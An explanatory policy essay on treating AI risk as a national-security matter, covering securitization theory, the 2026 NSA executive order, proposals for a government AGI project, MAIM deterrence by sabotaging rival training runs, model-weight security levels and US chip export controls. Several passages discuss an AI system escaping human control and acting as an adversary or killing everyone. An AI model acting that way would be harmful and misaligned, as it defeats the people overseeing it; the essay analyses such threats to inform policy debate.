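# Treating AI risk as a national-security matter: the case for it, the criticisms and the record

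## What it means to treat AI as a security matter

On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency best known for intercepting communications and breaking codes, the power to decide which AI models need special scrutiny. Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director decides using a classified test of a model's hacking ability. Some people who worry about AI risk welcomed the order. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called its safeguards "positive steps forward" and asked Congress to make them mandatory (Rocco, *New Executive Order Strengthens AI Oversight and Cybersecurity as Technology Advances*). But Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected in *Transparency and Accountability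 Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency would now judge the most powerful AI systems in secret, with no duty to give Congress an unclassified summary and no records that a journalist could request.

The argument predates the order. Since about 2023, some of the people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI have sought help from intelligence agencies, defence departments and export-control offices. These agencies have technical staff and secure buildings, and presidents listen to them. Civil-liberties groups, scholars of AI's present harms and many AI safety researchers answer that involving them brings more surveillance and secrecy, a sharper rivalry with China, and possibly less safety than before.

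### How an issue becomes a security issue

Scholars of international relations use "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the full theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which sorts issues by how a society handles them. Some never reach government. Political issues are handled through debate, laws and budgets, all of which opponents can contest. Securitized issues are handled outside this process because leaders claim that survival is at stake and the usual procedure is too slow.

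The amount of harm an issue causes is a poor guide to whether it gets treated as a security matter. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the theory, compares road accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people every year, yet most societies accept them as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify wars, mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

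The process starts with a speaker, called the "securitizing actor". *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, lists political leaders, bureaucracies, governments, lobbyists and pressure groups as possible speakers. In practice, holding office or having some other standing that makes people listen helps a great deal.

The speaker then claims that something valuable, called the referent object, may not survive. Traditionally the referent object is the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community, an animal species or the planet's climate.

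The speaker then needs the consent of an audience, which may be voters, a parliament, generals or fellow ministers. Until the audience agrees, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", and such moves often fail.

If the audience agrees, a government may take extraordinary measures, such as using force, working in secret, suspending rights or assuming powers that people would not have granted it before.

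Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* uses the idea of a "speech act" from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had noticed that people perform some actions by speaking, as when they marry by saying "I do" at a wedding. Wæver argued that a state official who calls a development a matter of "security" is similarly performing an action, which is to claim "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" against it.

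In the theory, a securitized danger can be real or imagined. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that securitization shows only that somebody's portrayal of a threat has persuaded people. Governments have securitized real threats, such as invading armies, and nonexistent ones, such as Iraqi weapons of mass destruction in 2003. So a person who thinks AI could kill everyone and a person who finds the idea absurd can agree that the NSA's new role is a step towards securitization. They would need evidence about AI to settle whether the danger is real.

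Later scholars thought the 1998 account was too simple. Some gave the audience a more active part. Others, Baele and Thomson report, pointed out that officials can securitize an issue almost without speaking, by putting up a fence, linking databases or founding a specialist office. This matters for AI because some of the activity takes place out of public view. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". If that is right, the only audience that had to agree was a small number of officials and company executives.

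Governments can also talk about security in milder terms. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 texts on AI by US government bodies, technical organizations and news media, and found two patterns in the government's language. In the first, the government names an adversary, presses for speed and justifies exceptional measures such as secrecy. In the second, it describes conditions that might lead to harm and asks for precautions, mostly through ordinary regulation. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 belonged largely to the second pattern, and the researchers coded its passages most often as "risk" and "regulation". The study, with 25 texts and only two news outlets, is too small to establish how common each pattern is, but it shows that "the government treats AI as a security matter" can describe quite different policies. The order of June 2026 combines the two patterns.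 An intelligence chief applies a secret test, which is very different from ordinary rule-making, but companies hand over their models voluntarily and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

### Why Wæver wanted less security

Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue moves from emergency measures back into ordinary law and politics. Wæver usually preferred it, largely because of the Cold War. Communist governments in Eastern Europe could label almost any unwelcome contact with the West a security problem and use that as a pretext to act against the people involved. Western politicians who pursued détente tried to remove the pretext by making those governments feel less threatened. Wæver summed up the aim as "less security, more politics!"

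His most basic reason concerns power. If an issue becomes a security problem when the people at the top declare it one, they can use the declaration to take control of it, and others have few ways to restrain them.

Wæver's other reasons are clearest in his discussion of the environment, which many people in the 1990s wanted to call a security problem so that governments would act. He doubted that this was wise. The word "security" suggests a threat, a defence and a state that does the defending, which fits pollution badly because hardly anyone intends it. The word also encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and to blame other countries when their own factories are part of the problem. And security protects whatever exists now, whether or not it deserves protection. Buzan thought it might work better to make producers, consumers and tax officials account for environmental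 costs than to give the state emergency powers.

How far this applies to AI depends on the danger in question. If a company loses control of a system it built in good faith, the problem is more like pollution, because the source is domestic and no foreign enemy intended the harm. One could reply that the system itself might then act as an adversary. A hostile state that uses a model to break into hospitals and banks is an enemy with intentions, which is a kind of threat security agencies are used to handling. Many people in the dispute worry about both dangers, which is one reason they misunderstand each other.

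Some critics of Wæver's preference argue that climate change is so grave that governments ought to securitize it, because nothing else will free the necessary resources. People who take AI risk to security agencies reason similarly. Ordinary politics may need years to pass a law, and they do not think there are years to spare. Wæver's case is about what securitization usually does, so it allows for exceptions. Whether AI risk is one depends largely on whether ordinary politics can act in time.

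### The nation or humanity

Two ministers who have read the same briefing about an AI model that could shut down power grids might respond differently. One might tell parliament that their country must build such a model before its rival does, or it will be at the rival's mercy. The other might say that the model would endanger every country's grid no matter who built it, so all countries must agree not to build it.

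Both ministers believe in the danger and want urgent action. The first is attempting national securitization, in which the nation is the referent object and rival states are part of the threat. The second is attempting macrosecuritization, which works above the national level and here has all of humanity as its referent object. Their policies are nearly opposite, since the first wants speed and the second wants restraint.

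Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, observed that states readily cast one another as threats, whereas appeals on behalf of the whole world struggle to find an audience. There is no world electorate to persuade. The two kinds of appeal can coexist, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that competition between states can undo the coordination that a global danger requires. The political scientist Nathan Sears has argued from past cases that appeals about national threats tend to win out over those about global ones.

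A single policy can attract both sorts of supporter, which makes it hard to tell why an ally supports it. Carson welcomed the June order because AI can create exploitable flaws in software. In *AFPI Responds to New AI EO*, Mahmood (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, as a step towards "complete AI dominance" for the United States.

### One sentence from 2023

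On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the best-known warning about AI, a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

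The four parts of the theory fit the statement unevenly. The speakers were scientists and executives, not officials, and their authority came from knowing the technology. Several were also building it, which made some listeners take the warning more seriously and others suspect a motive. The referent object was humanity, since "extinction" concerns no country in particular. This makes the statement a clear case of attempted macrosecuritization. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found the same framing to be dominant, though not universal, among American technical organizations. One exception in the wider debate is *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay in which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the US government to take charge of building advanced AI and stay ahead of China.

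The signatories did not name an audience, but some governments responded. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence to the European Parliament that September. In November, 28 countries and the European Union accepted part of the claim, acknowledging in a joint declaration at Bletchley Park, in England, that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

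The signatories proposed no extraordinary measures, and most of what governments did next was fairly ordinary: summits, new testing institutes and reporting rules. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war doesn't settle whether the response should be ordinary or extraordinary. Governments have met both dangers with vaccines and arms-control treaties, but also with lockdowns, secret laboratories and large arsenals. Two people could therefore sign the same sentence in 2023 and then work for opposing policies.

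### The people and the agencies

AI safety advocates work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, including a loss of human control over it. They fear that companies will move too fast, each releasing stronger systems because its competitors are about to. They also fear that the state will neglect the problem, and many fear that it will respond with a military programme that speeds up the race and hides its accidents.

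AI ethics scholars study harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few corporations. They fear that companies will keep taking people's data and automating decisions about them with little accountability, and that the state will use the same tools to watch and sort its citizens. Hickok raises both concerns about the June order, which gives the NSA early access to systems that companies trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people but contains nothing on privacy or civil liberties.

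The camps overlap, and many people belong to neither. The camps are not divided over testing itself. Hickok wanted the government to set a robust evaluation standard for AI, as long as it was public, and Carson wanted testing before release to be compulsory. The harder disagreement is over who should do the testing and who gets to see the results.

Four agencies come up again and again:

- The NSA, part of the US Department of Defense, gathers foreign intelligence from electronic signals and helps to defend the government's most sensitive computer systems.
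- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models under voluntary agreements with their developers.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, the legal limits on sending goods and technology abroad, including advanced AI chips.
- The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's science and technology department, tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and publishes many of its findings.

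CAISI and the British institute both had "Safety" in their names until 2025, and dropping the word matches a wider change. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described an apparent shift in US policy from AI safety (making systems act in line with human values) to AI security (protecting them from outside attack). The NSA's ambitions have also grown. In August, DiMolfetta reported that the agency wants access to "all" AI models, according to a top official (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

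Some participants want security agencies in the lead, because they hold the relevant secrets and know how to keep spies out. Others favor export controls and a lead over China, which they hope would allow time for caution. Technology companies often argue against regulation on the grounds that it would give China the lead. Trump has used a version of this argument. He refused to sign an earlier draft of the June order, which would have set a 90-day review period, because he feared it would harm America's lead, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

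Civil-liberties groups and AI ethics scholars object to the security framing itself. Some AI safety advocates object only to its national focus, and would present AI as a threat to all of humanity instead. A third group wants civilian regulators to write binding rules on AI in public, with courts to hear appeals.

Much of this debate depends on questions of fact, including whether China is in a race of the kind American officials describe, what happened when scientists on the atomic bomb project raised safety concerns, and whether security agencies get vulnerabilities repaired or keep them for their own use. It also matters whether public testing of AI models has survived the agencies' growing role, and whether a company can keep its own safety limits once a government wants them removed.

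## The case for giving security agencies a leading role

Some people who want security agencies to lead came to that view reluctantly. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) describes himself as a believer in the private sector who would almost never ask for heavy government involvement in an industry. He made an exception for advanced AI after working at an AI company.

The argument starts from the danger of advanced AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), a report for the US State Department, compared its risks to those of weapons of mass destruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise but released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. A similar group could do far more harm if an AI system guided it through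 designing and spreading a pathogen. Both papers also treat superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, as a serious prospect. Such a system might enable a state to neutralize a rival's nuclear forces, or might kill everyone if the state lost control of it.

Proponents also argue that the companies building these systems cannot protect them from foreign spies. A trained model is a large file of numbers. Anyone who copies the file has the model and can remove its safeguards, so the developer's precautions no longer matter after a theft.

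Governments have secret information and the power to compel others to act. Much of what experts know about weapons of mass destruction is classified, so Hendrycks and colleagues want government testers to check whether a model would help someone build one. Intelligence agencies also know how foreign hackers break into computer systems, and they seldom tell private firms.

Aschenbrenner argues in his chapter *Lock Down the Labs* that companies must be compelled to tighten security. If tight security slowed research by 10%, a company that accepted the delay would fall behind competitors that refused it, so each would have a reason to refuse. Yet the country would do better if all of them accepted, because it would keep a lead that it would otherwise lose to theft.

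Another argument for a security role is political. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, an essay critical of the whole approach, Leicht thought Republicans had very little interest in regulating a commercial technology but might agree to make a strategic one safer. Among Democrats, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, was already warning about the security risks of AI. The executive order of June 2026 partly supports this argument. A Republican president gave the NSA a role in reviewing AI models on security grounds, but he had first rejected a stricter draft on another security ground, the fear of losing America's lead.

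### Five levels of protection

The claim about spies is easier to examine than the others, because the RAND Corporation, a research institute that has long advised the US military, published a scale for it in 2024. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the strongest attacker a company could probably stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or attack whatever target is easiest.
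- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates and disloyal employees.
- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies.
- Level 5 stops most operations by the very best of those agencies, even when they make the theft a top priority.

Google DeepMind had a similar scale. Aschenbrenner noted that in 2024 the company rated itself at 0, the lowest level, and he thought it probably had the best security of any AI developer. A year later, *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post that draws on RAND's work, similarly concluded that AI companies were a long way from being able to keep out a determined state.

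Aschenbrenner lists some of the requirements for the top level of security. Datacentres would be cut off from outside networks and guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would work under constant monitoring in sealed rooms of the kind governments use for secret documents, and would have less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar agency would keep trying to break in to test the defences.

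A company can pay for guards and sealed rooms, but it cannot issue security clearances or threaten a leaker with prison, and it lacks the NSA's experience of state attacks. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who estimated that even after a company's best crash effort to protect its model weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its top priority. The expert thought that only something close to a government project would bring the chance of theft below 10%. Aschenbrenner does not name the expert, and the estimate is an untested judgement.

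Government security has failed too. Aschenbrenner's list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government. He admits this record is imperfect but argues that nobody else has the infrastructure or the know-how.

Part of the industry is trying to achieve state-proof security with less state control. In *Security*, a talk on protecting datacentres and model weights, a co-leader of the Security Level 5 Task Force described a group of about 40 people from different companies and institutions who want American AI developers to have the option of level 5 within three years. If they succeed, the case for a government takeover weakens, though the companies would still need clearances and intelligence from the state. Either approach could slow research. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that state-proof security would slow it a lot,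 including research on safety.

### Emergency measures first, then a regulator

The State Department commissioned *Defense in Depth* in November 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that had existed for about a year, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. The firm spent thirteen months on it and spoke to more than 200 people in governments, AI companies, cloud providers and safety organizations. It released the report on March 11, 2024, with a disclaimer that the views in it were not the department's.

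Harris and colleagues worried about theft and loss of control, and traced both to competition, which pushes AI companies to put spending on capabilities ahead of safety and security. They feared that rules made at the normal pace could come too late, so they proposed that the president's administration act first, over one to three years. It would set up an observatory to follow AI development, impose interim safety rules on developers, create a task force to enforce them, and control the supply chain for advanced AI, including chips. Meanwhile, agencies would train staff and write contingency plans, and the government would fund safety research.

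Congress would then make the system permanent. It would create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with the power to license AI development, and make companies civilly and criminally liable for the harm they cause. In the last stage, the United States would try to write the safeguards into international law, with an international AI agency to verify that countries complied.

Harris and colleagues used "breakout time" to decide how strict the rules should be. This is the time somebody would need to train, from scratch, a model that matches the best existing one. Their worked example aimed for a breakout time of 18 months for a model equal to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. That target can no longer be met, since anybody can download better models than GPT-4. Harris and colleagues did expect regulators to set their own thresholds and revise them.

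Of all the proposals here, this one gives security agencies the most temporary role. It treats AI as an emergency to gain time, then hands it over to a regulator, the courts and a treaty, so desecuritization is part of the plan. The risk is that the handover never happens. Leicht considers securitization irreversible because few of the people involved want to go back once information is secret, companies depend on defence contracts and the Pentagon has a budget line. The June 2026 order resembles a weak version of Gladstone's first stage, with voluntary testing instead of compulsory rules, and it excludes the licensing that Gladstone wanted later.

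In a later talk, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall, one of the authors, argued that people worried about AI should have gone to Washington sooner. Beall recalled that many of them had thought it dangerous to talk to officials about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or outdo people at most work, because doing so might speed up the race. Beall thinks their silence is one reason many officials still don't know that AGI could be close, or don't believe it.

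### A forecast of a government project

Aschenbrenner's essay came out three months after Gladstone's report and went much further. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some form of AGI project, which he called "The Project".

He expected the government to respond to AI much as it had to Covid-19. In late February 2020 almost nobody in authority seemed worried, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. He expected AI models to improve startlingly each year until a frightening demonstration, such as a model hacking critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the leading companies persuaded officials that AI was a decisive military technology.

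Aschenbrenner thought the AI companies might merge their efforts more or less voluntarily and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, so the Project would not have to mean nationalization. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power. He wanted more oversight than the Manhattan Project had, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials.

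He called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", though he also gave reasons to welcome the outcome. One was that the head of a private company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained armed governments. He thought the radical proposal was to let chief executives hold military power and hope that they would be benevolent.

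Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have a large lead so that it could use part of it for safety work. Suppose the tests of a new system give ambiguous results, and the developers want to delay the next training run by three months to find out why. A country with a two-year lead would still be ahead after the delay, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a rival that might take fewer precautions. Under his plan, once the United States was clearly winning, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for limits on China's own work. He did not think ordinary regulation could cope with a year in which the situation changed every week.

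This works only if the people running The Project choose to use their lead to make time for safety work. They might prefer to extend it, and Aschenbrenner admits that he is not confident a government project would be competent. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes what a safer project would need, though a government in a hurry could leave all of it out. Leaders would decide in advance what level of risk would require work to stop, and technical staff as well as managers could trigger a pause. Staff could dissent through protected channels, and the project would keep the option of abandoning rapid development.

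Leicht disputes the claim that a government AI project is coming anyway. He argues that investors are already paying for AI development, so the government doesn't need to, and that many of Trump's allies in the technology industry want less state involvement and spending. He also notes that several of the people predicting a security takeover would gain from one. Large AI companies would be harder to challenge once they had close ties to the government, defence-technology firms would win contracts, and safety advocates would get a hearing from Republicans. If everybody prepares for a takeover because they expect one, they may help bring it about. These motives don't show that the forecast is wrong, but they are a good reason to check how accurate it has been.

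In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions as of May 21, 2026, and found that most of those about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. Most of the political ones had not come true. The leading companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions and the government had not used its emergency powers over industry for such a project. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reaches a similar conclusion, with security agencies more involved but no Project. The deadline has not passed, but Aschenbrenner has so far been much more accurate about the technology than about the government, and the case for The Project depends on both.

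The idea received an official endorsement in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It suggested multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they need. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly so that the United States could be careful without falling behind, but the Commission attached no safety conditions to its recommendation.

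### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence is a matter of national security, but argues that a Manhattan Project to build it would be a terrible mistake. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang headed Scale AI, a data company with a new defence contract, when the paper came out.

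Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. A state that builds superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it stays in control. If it does, it can dominate them. If it doesn't, the system endangers them along with everybody else.
2. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds.
3. They also have the means. Their spies can find out what the project is doing. Insiders and hackers can then quietly spoil the training, so that the finished model disappoints. If that fails, the rivals can openly attack the datacentre's cooling or power supply by computer, and in the last resort they can bomb it.
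4. The builder cannot reliably prevent this. A datacentre above ground has no defence against hypersonic missiles. One deep underground could take three to five times as long to build and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be open to hackers and disloyal staff.
5. Since each state expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, none makes one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China, but proposes that the standoff be temporary. While it lasts, states would have reason to accept inspections to avoid sabotage, and they might eventually develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

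A Manhattan Project for AI would fit badly with this approach. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine the government gathering chips and researchers in a desert compound that satellites could easily see. China would have to trust the United States not to lose control of the system or use it to dictate terms, and would be more likely to attack first. Hendrycks and colleagues think severe escalation is the typical outcome. They also warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who would tolerate at most a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere.

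Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Aschenbrenner about security. Aschenbrenner considers protection against the best state spies necessary for survival, while they would protect model weights only from terrorists and ideological insiders. They argue that security strong enough to stop state spies would take years, drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and make China more likely to attack.

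Security agencies would still have several jobs under this plan: watching foreign projects, preparing cyberattacks against them and telling American companies how foreign hackers operate. The plan also calls for tracking advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue states. At home it proposes compulsory testing and legal liability but, unlike Gladstone, no licensing.

MAIM depends on seeing a dangerous project in time. A project to build superintelligence would be harder to identify than a missile silo, because it could share a datacentre with ordinary commercial services and its decisive advance might be a change in software. MAIM's proponents reply that most AI companies are easy to spy on, since an unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the office chat program Slack would be enough. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. They suggest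 that AI inspectors might one day check a rival's code without revealing its secrets, an idea they call speculative.

Their reply works only while security stays poor. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which otherwise credits the scheme with slowing both sides down, points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Proposals from different supporters of a leading role for security agencies therefore conflict, because an NSA that helped American companies reach level 5 would weaken the deterrent that Hendrycks and colleagues rely on. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest an understanding between states not to fortify datacentres, like the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. But one supposed attraction of MAIM is that it works without lengthy treaty negotiations.

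Sabotage might also start a war. Aschenbrenner, too, expected states to be tempted to strike an enemy's datacentres, and he counted this among the dangers of the coming decade. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out in advance which actions would provoke which response, to build datacentres far from cities and to improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. They respond to the charge of advocating attacks by saying that they are describing a form of deterrence, as Cold War analysts described mutual destruction without wanting it. That may answer the charge, but it leaves open how a nuclear-armed state would react to losing its most valuable datacentre.

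Covert sabotage can also fail to deter. The paper notes that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which gives saboteurs cover. But victims who think they have a bug don't learn that their rival will stop them, so they aren't deterred. A real bug could also be mistaken for an attack and lead to retaliation.

### Later views and the Genesis Mission

Gladstone's founders, Edouard and Jeremie Harris, returned to the subject with *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which examines what it would take to protect such a project but not whether the project would be wise. They visited datacentres with former or serving intelligence officers and special-operations soldiers, according to *Securing Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with them. Their findings count against the view that a government project would solve the security problem. Many of the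 parts come from abroad, and moving production home would take years. A project built from today's components could contain Chinese spying or sabotage devices from the start.

Aschenbrenner now runs an investment fund named after his essay. In November 2026 he told its investors to expect "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina, 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*). That is about two years earlier than he forecast in 2024 and would leave the government even less time to organize a project. He was also betting on Anthropic, a private AI company. The bet doesn't show that he has changed his mind, since an investor can back a private company and still think the state will eventually take charge.

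RAND has moved towards keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarized a RAND strategy that treats the path to superintelligence as too uncertain for a single plan. Under the strategy, the government would learn to monitor AI development at home and abroad, build technology to verify possible agreements, reform the security agencies and prepare for emergencies. RAND's researchers want to secure both American advantage and humanity's survival, and they do not assume a crash programme would achieve either. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, goes further and argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misguiding AI policy.

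The Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order on November 24, 2025, is the closest thing to a Manhattan Project that the government has started. *Intro to Skynet*, a commentary by Houk, repeats that comparison and describes a single platform that will connect the Energy Department's supercomputers and national laboratories. According to a 2026 brief from the America First Policy Institute, the department plans to use the platform to automate scientific research with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves.

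The Genesis Mission resembles what these writers proposed mostly in setting and tone. The Energy Department owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and the order treats AI as nationally urgent. But the mission applies AI to science. It does not put the government in charge of building superintelligence, which Aschenbrenner predicted and the Commission wanted. It also creates neither the regulator that Gladstone proposed nor the inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to negotiate with China. The leading AI companies are still separate businesses racing one another.

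## The case for export controls and a lead over China

People who want the United States to stay ahead of China in AI can support export controls instead of a government AI project. Export controls leave development to private companies and limit what China can buy. Since October 2022, the United States has used them to restrict China's supply of the specialized chips that train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

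Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the policy's best-known supporter among people who worry about AI risk. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would get clearly ahead in powerful AI, if only for a time. They would develop it quickly, guard their supply chain, and keep chips and chipmaking machines from their adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported the coalition. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition and taking the same deal.

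### What a lead is for

Amodei made his argument about power most clearly in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025. He argued that the controls mattered more now that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released models that came close to the best American ones and cost less to train. Some people had taken the release as proof that the controls had failed.

Models get better as developers spend more on training them. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same result for less money, but companies spend the savings on better models, so they keep needing more chips. Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected American companies to have those chips. He feared that if China had them too, it would direct more talent and money to military uses and,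 with its large industrial base, pull ahead in everything. If China didn't have them, he expected the United States and its allies to lead, perhaps for a long time, because AI systems can help build better ones.

He added that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not medicine or science. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* more critically described the choice as one between American-owned and Chinese-owned all-powerful AI. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder.

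Amodei connected export controls to safety research, which the DeepSeek essay never mentions, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He argued that keeping chips from autocracies for a few years would give democracies a buffer, which they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. He added that laws and industry standards could meanwhile restrain competition among their own companies.

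A lead might also make it easier to enforce an agreement to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos that month, Amodei said an agreement with China would be very hard to enforce. If China had no chips, he said, the agreement would be among a few Western companies, and he was confident he could reach one with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Controls could also help with a treaty between governments. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are, and a licensing system starts to create a record of that. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to carry a way to show whether they had been diverted. But the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, and describes on-site audits only as "periodic". Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems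 With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, or a cheat can move the chips before the auditors arrive.

### How the controls work

The rules score each chip by its "total processing performance", which is roughly how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Under the rules of October 2023, any chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for China. Some weaker chips also need one if they have high performance for their size, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips to replace a large one.

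The exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security for the licence. Under a "presumption of denial" the bureau almost always refuses, while under "case-by-case review" it may approve the application if the exporter meets certain conditions.

The United States applies its export controls to chip factories in Taiwan through the "foreign direct product rule". The rule covers items made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. The United States can therefore forbid TSMC to make advanced AI chips for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. It also restricts sales of chipmaking machines to China, and it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan, which make some of the most important machines, to adopt similar limits.

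### Four years of changing rules

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its banned H100 with slower links, and sold it in China for several months in 2023. The 2023 revision dropped the link-speed test, so it covered the H800, and extended the licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies in other countries. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which scores about 2,400 on the rules' measure of processing power. Amodei wanted the government to ban the H20 too, although it is less efficient for training models than for running finished ones.

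In January 2025, days before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on quantity for most other countries. It also put controls on the weights of some of the most advanced closed models. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

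This left some confusion about the old ones. On May 31, 2026, the bureau issued guidance that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, in force since November 2023, still applied (*Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig). According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), such companies may have had 18 months to buy Blackwell chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, without a licence. Trump administration officials dispute that there was ever a gap.

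The Trump administration halted H20 exports to China in April 2025 and let them resume three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After a summit with Xi Jinping late that year, Trump said he would also allow exports of the H200, which scores more than six times as high as the H20. Amodei called this "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026).

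The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on January 15. It moved chips that score below 21,000 and have memory speeds below a set limit from presumed denial to case-by-case review. Exporters may send China at most half as many of a given chip as its maker has shipped to American customers, and they must show that the exports will not delay American orders. An independent American laboratory has to test samples of each shipment, and the Chinese buyer has to screen remote users of the chips. The government also collects a 25% tariff when the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

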